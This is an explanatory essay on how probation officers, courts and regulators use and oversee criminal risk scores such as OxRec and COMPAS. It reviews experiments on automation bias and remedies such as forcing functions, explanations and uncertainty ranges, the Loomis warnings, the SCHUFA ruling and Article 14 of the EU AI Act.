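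They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm, and that the required justification grows with the stakes. This makes their position easier to defend than the paper's title suggests. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence from a state that denies parole hearings because of a score. An officer who uses a score to decide whom to see first needs much less evidence, especially if she would otherwise go in alphabetical order.

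### A score moved to a new purpose

A score can also lose its justification when an agency starts using it for a different decision. Suppose the man's probation service uses the 34% to decide who gets a place on a drug treatment course, and a court then uses it to choose between probation and prison. The court is using the same prediction for a decision that differs in almost every other way.

Sending someone on a needless course might be a twentieth as bad as failing to prevent an offence, while imprisoning someone needlessly might be as bad as failing to prevent one. Even if both actions always worked, the risk needed to justify them would be about 5% for the course and 50% for prison. A label such as "medium" that was chosen for treatment decisions would therefore be a poor guide for a court deciding whether to imprison someone.

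A court would also use the facts behind the score differently. The entry for drug misuse gives the probation service a reason to offer the man help, but in court it would count towards sending him to prison. Sentencing also depends on how much blame he deserves, which the score was not designed to measure. People who admit to drug use to get treatment may stop admitting it once they learn that the answer can lengthen a sentence, so using the score in sentencing could make it less accurate for both purposes.

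Scores are sometimes used for decisions they weren't designed for. Louisiana's TIGER was meant to direct counselling and training, but the state later used it to bar prisoners from parole hearings. In State v. Loomis, a convicted man challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Scores can also be repurposed to help people rather than punish them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that agencies use the Public Safety Assessment, which was designed for decisions about release and bail, to choose people for supervised release. The score may identify people who are likely to get into trouble, but it doesn't show whether supervision would help them.

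A score can also mislead when the only change is where it is used, as with OxRec in the Netherlands. Wang and colleagues cite jurisdictions that used the Public Safety Assessment and detained too many people, because violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common there as in the data used to build the tool.

Validating the man's score again on people awaiting sentence would answer only part of the court's question. The court would also need to know how often similar people reoffend after prison and after probation, preferably from a study that assigned sentences at random. Judges would rarely allow such a study, but courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Researchers can use those differences to estimate how prison affects later offending, at least for people whose sentence depends on which judge they get.

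## What helps a reviewer use a score well?

Officers can misuse even a suitable, well-tested score by accepting a wrong estimate or rejecting a right one. Most proposed remedies try to stop officers from accepting wrong estimates, but making them disagree with the tool more often is not enough. Suppose a tool's yes-or-no predictions are right in 75 of 100 cases, and an officer always follows them. If a remedy leads her to reject ten of the 25 wrong predictions and ten of the 75 right ones, she will agree with the tool less often but still make 25 mistakes.

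### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI system made suggestions, but it missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

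In the plain designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, along with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

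Forcing reduced errors when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Going by these averages, they found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% in the plain designs. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its advice still did far better than either group.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Participants who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that picks the screen its officers prefer may pick a less protective one. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only for participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Across all meals, neither they nor the other participants improved.

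Asking an officer to record her own estimate first is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt. Its effect on reliance is uncertain, because participants in the Carnegie Mellon experiment who answered first gave final estimates closer to the tool's. But the agency would learn what its officers think without the score. The Dutch inspectorate could not establish whether probation staff would have reached different conclusions without OxRec, and recorded first estimates would have helped it find out.

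### More time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps. These are the experiments on student results that Collins criticised. In the first experiment, 47 workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction. They rejected the AI's deliberately reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25.

The original predictions had been correct, so people who rejected a reversed one got the answer right. People disagreed with about 10% of the AI's other predictions however long they had, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree in general. But the sample was small, and the researchers had picked reversed cases they expected people to be able to catch.

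The second experiment had 479 workers, who could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and a label saying which it was. When the AI's confidence was low and its prediction was wrong, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw its predictions. Over all cases, the group was right 61.9% of the time, no better than workers who never saw the AI. The experiment can't show whether the label or the extra time made the difference. A group that got the same time limits without the label became more likely to reject the AI's high-confidence predictions, perhaps because the long pauses made it seem unreliable.

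### Withholding unreliable scores

Workers who saw no AI predictions were right in 61.8% of the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, far more often than the group with the label. The AI was right in 60% of all cases and 70% of the half in which it was confident, so it was right in only about 50% of the rest. Hiding those predictions would have deprived workers of little useful information. Rastogi and colleagues did not test hiding them, but their results suggest that an agency should consider withholding a score when it knows the score is unreliable.

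The agency would need a clear rule for when to withhold a score. OxRec's Dutch version had no way to record psychosis, for example, so the probation services could have withheld the result for people known to have it. The officer would also need to know why the score was missing, or she might take a blank space to mean low risk. Withholding the score improves decisions only if her own judgement in such cases is better.

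### Explanations

The evidence on whether explanations help people spot bad advice is mostly discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no advice. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better.

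A good model may be useful without explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the image. The increase from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

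Some evidence does suggest that explanations can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) tested people without medical training on radiology reports. In some tasks where both the participants and the AI were wrong, participants switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's mistake. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions.

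Other studies cannot settle the matter because they include no bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that increased agreement with it, including blind trust, would have improved accuracy.

A probation officer could use a much simpler explanation than a highlighted X-ray. If the report showed that the entry for drug misuse raised the man's estimated risk from 23% to 34%, she would know to check that entry and might find the clean drug test that contradicts it. None of these trials tested a list of checkable facts. An agency could test one by planting errors in practice files and counting how many its officers find with and without the list.

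### Ranges and feedback

The agency could also print "28% to 41%" beside the man's 34%. Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only a little, although officials sometimes worry about losing it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, and numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

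Some readers react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that 8% to 20% of participants in earlier studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, while 25% to 49% took it as a sign of honesty and competence. In small focus groups, women with less education found a confidence interval confusing.

These studies measured trust, so they don't show whether a range leads to better decisions. The closest evidence comes from one of Buçinca and colleagues' plain designs, which displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure and did no better than the explanation alone. A range is still worth printing because it shows an officer that the man might belong in the low band, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent many errors.

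Training with feedback can show officers how cases turn out, which they rarely learn in their work. But Green and Chen's participants became less accurate when they learned the outcome of each case, because they moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%. Feedback can also mislead, as when Rastogi and colleagues' practice cases made the AI look more accurate than it was.

Feedback on groups of cases might avoid both problems. An agency could tell an officer that of the 50 people whose risk she put at about 30%, 22 had a new conviction. She would learn that her estimates were too low without being tempted to treat each outcome as foreseeable. This proposal still needs a trial.

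### The Loomis warnings

Courts and legislators have mostly adopted remedies without trials. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence. A report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The company keeps its method secret, so nobody can see how it calculates the scores.
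- The scores come from group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- The tool relies on a national sample, and no study has validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The developers designed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* lists a further warning, that such tools need constant testing and adjustment.

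The case gives some reason to doubt that warnings work. Eric Loomis's report already included a warning that COMPAS should not be used to determine the severity of a sentence. The sentencing judge still cited Loomis's high risk on COMPAS, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. One case can't show how judges usually respond. The Supreme Court required the new warnings without evidence that they would change anything.

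The content of the warnings is also hard to use. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much. The warnings are the same on every report, so they can't help her distinguish a good score from a bad one. The label in the student experiment may have helped with that. She could act on a sentence such as "in tests on local defendants, this tool overstated the risk by about five points." Researchers could compare general warnings with specific ones like this by giving judges the same hypothetical cases with correct and altered scores.

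### When a score counts as a decision

European law focuses instead on whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company that only supplies scores could argue that its customers make the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it, even if a person makes the final decision.

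The ruling makes a score's influence a legal question, but that influence is hard to measure because officials can agree with a score without using it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* cites a statistical analysis by researchers at VU Amsterdam, who found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on Dutch probation staff's final judgements. For violence, OxRec was the strongest factor. But some of this apparent influence may come from staff reaching the same conclusion as OxRec on their own. Hiding the score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, would give a court much better evidence.

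The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and an official meaningfully reviews each case before the selection has consequences. That official has to know how the system works and how it influences the decision. The authority consulted on more detailed advice in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and published the final version that July.

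Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the whitepaper's main advice. Reviewers should understand AI and consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. The software should present information in context and help prevent automation bias, and the review should come at a suitable point in the process. This advice is sensible, but an officer who follows it must still avoid counting a fact again when the score already includes it.

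Agencies can struggle to prove that they meet this standard. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has acknowledged the regulator's concern that it did not always carry out a meaningful review after an automated selection, or had not yet shown that it did.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The article doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors in practice, and awareness of a bias may do little to prevent it.

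These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before the amendment, the Dutch inspectorate expected most of the rules to apply to OxRec only from 2 August 2030 because the tool was already in use.

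The Act may not cover simple risk scores. The probation services argued that OxRec is not an AI system because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the Act doesn't require continued learning, and that a computer had derived OxRec's weights from data. The inspectorate excluded Static-99R because people had devised its rules.

Bijlsma and colleagues find that distinction unconvincing, because Static-99R also came from statistical research and the exception for human-made rules seems meant for simpler software, such as a program that sorts a database. They warn that a broad definition would turn the Act into a law on statistics in general, while a narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty. Either definition would exclude a score that staff work out on paper, since the Act covers only machine-based systems. The EU Court of Justice will have to settle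 how broad the definition is.

### Can oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on defendants and loans with Chen, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. Many policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
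2. Research suggests that people can't reliably do what this requires, such as noticing errors and correcting for bias.
3. The condition therefore gives false reassurance. Agencies can adopt faulty tools, and the blame for mistakes falls on front-line staff instead of the people who chose the tool.

Green proposes making the institution responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

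The AI Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people. The inspectorate thought OxRec seemed at first sight to fit this description, but was in principle outside the ban because a member of staff makes the final assessment. Yet staff could not tell from the software that it was using the wrong formula.

One reply is that people sometimes do catch errors. Allegheny County's call screeners were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had made wrong. But they had a lot of information about each family, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement. A reviewer may also be worth having for reasons besides accuracy, since she can listen to the person affected, explain the decision and change it. Green's proposal is compatible with this, because he wants agencies to stop treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety.

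More seriously, institutions can fail in the same way as individuals. The Dutch probation services had OxRec validated and still missed its software errors for years. Public approval in 2018 might not have exposed them either. Green is right that a reviewer's oversight can't make up for an untested tool, but an institution's paperwork can't either, unless it includes tests that the tool could fail and somebody repeats them.

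The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took up part of this criticism in a September 2025 report. The report identifies common mistaken assumptions about oversight and proposes practical safeguards, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

### Questions about the 34%

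The probation officer can answer some questions herself from the man's file and the tool's documentation.

| Question for the officer | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Which event and period does the number cover? | A new conviction within two years, for any kind of offence |
| Are the recorded facts correct? | She checks all three. If the entry for drug misuse is wrong, his risk is 23% |
| What does she know that the formula leaves out? | He has moved away from his old friends, if she can confirm it |
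| Would a small error change what she does? | Possibly, because the medium band starts at 30% |
| What did she think before she saw the score? | 20%, so she should be able to say why she moved to 30% |

Others require records from many cases, access to the software or authority over policy, so only the agency can answer them.

| Question for the agency | What an answer would involve |
|---|---|
| Do the ranking and the percentages hold up on recent local cases? | Checking whether about 34 in 100 new people with his score are reconvicted |
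| Does the software apply the formula correctly? | Working out his total of −0.66 by hand and comparing the results |
| How much does an omitted fact matter? | Looking up similar people who moved away, of whom 8 in 40 were reconvicted |
| What would closer supervision achieve? | A trial, or similar evidence, that it lowers a risk like his from 34% to 30% |
| Why does the medium band start at 30%? | Stating how bad a needless intervention is compared with a missed offence |
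| Do overrides make predictions better or worse? | Comparing officers' first and final estimates with what happened |

The two lists depend on each other. The officer can confirm that the man has moved, but without the agency's figures she can only guess whether the move should lower her estimate by one point or 14. Even a perfectly validated formula can give her a wrong result if somebody else's drug record is in the man's file.

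If the agency can't answer the first two questions on its list, she can't find out whether 34% is right by reading the file more carefully. She should then base her advice mainly on facts she can verify, and say in her report that nobody has shown the percentage to be reliable, so that the court doesn't give it more weight than she did.
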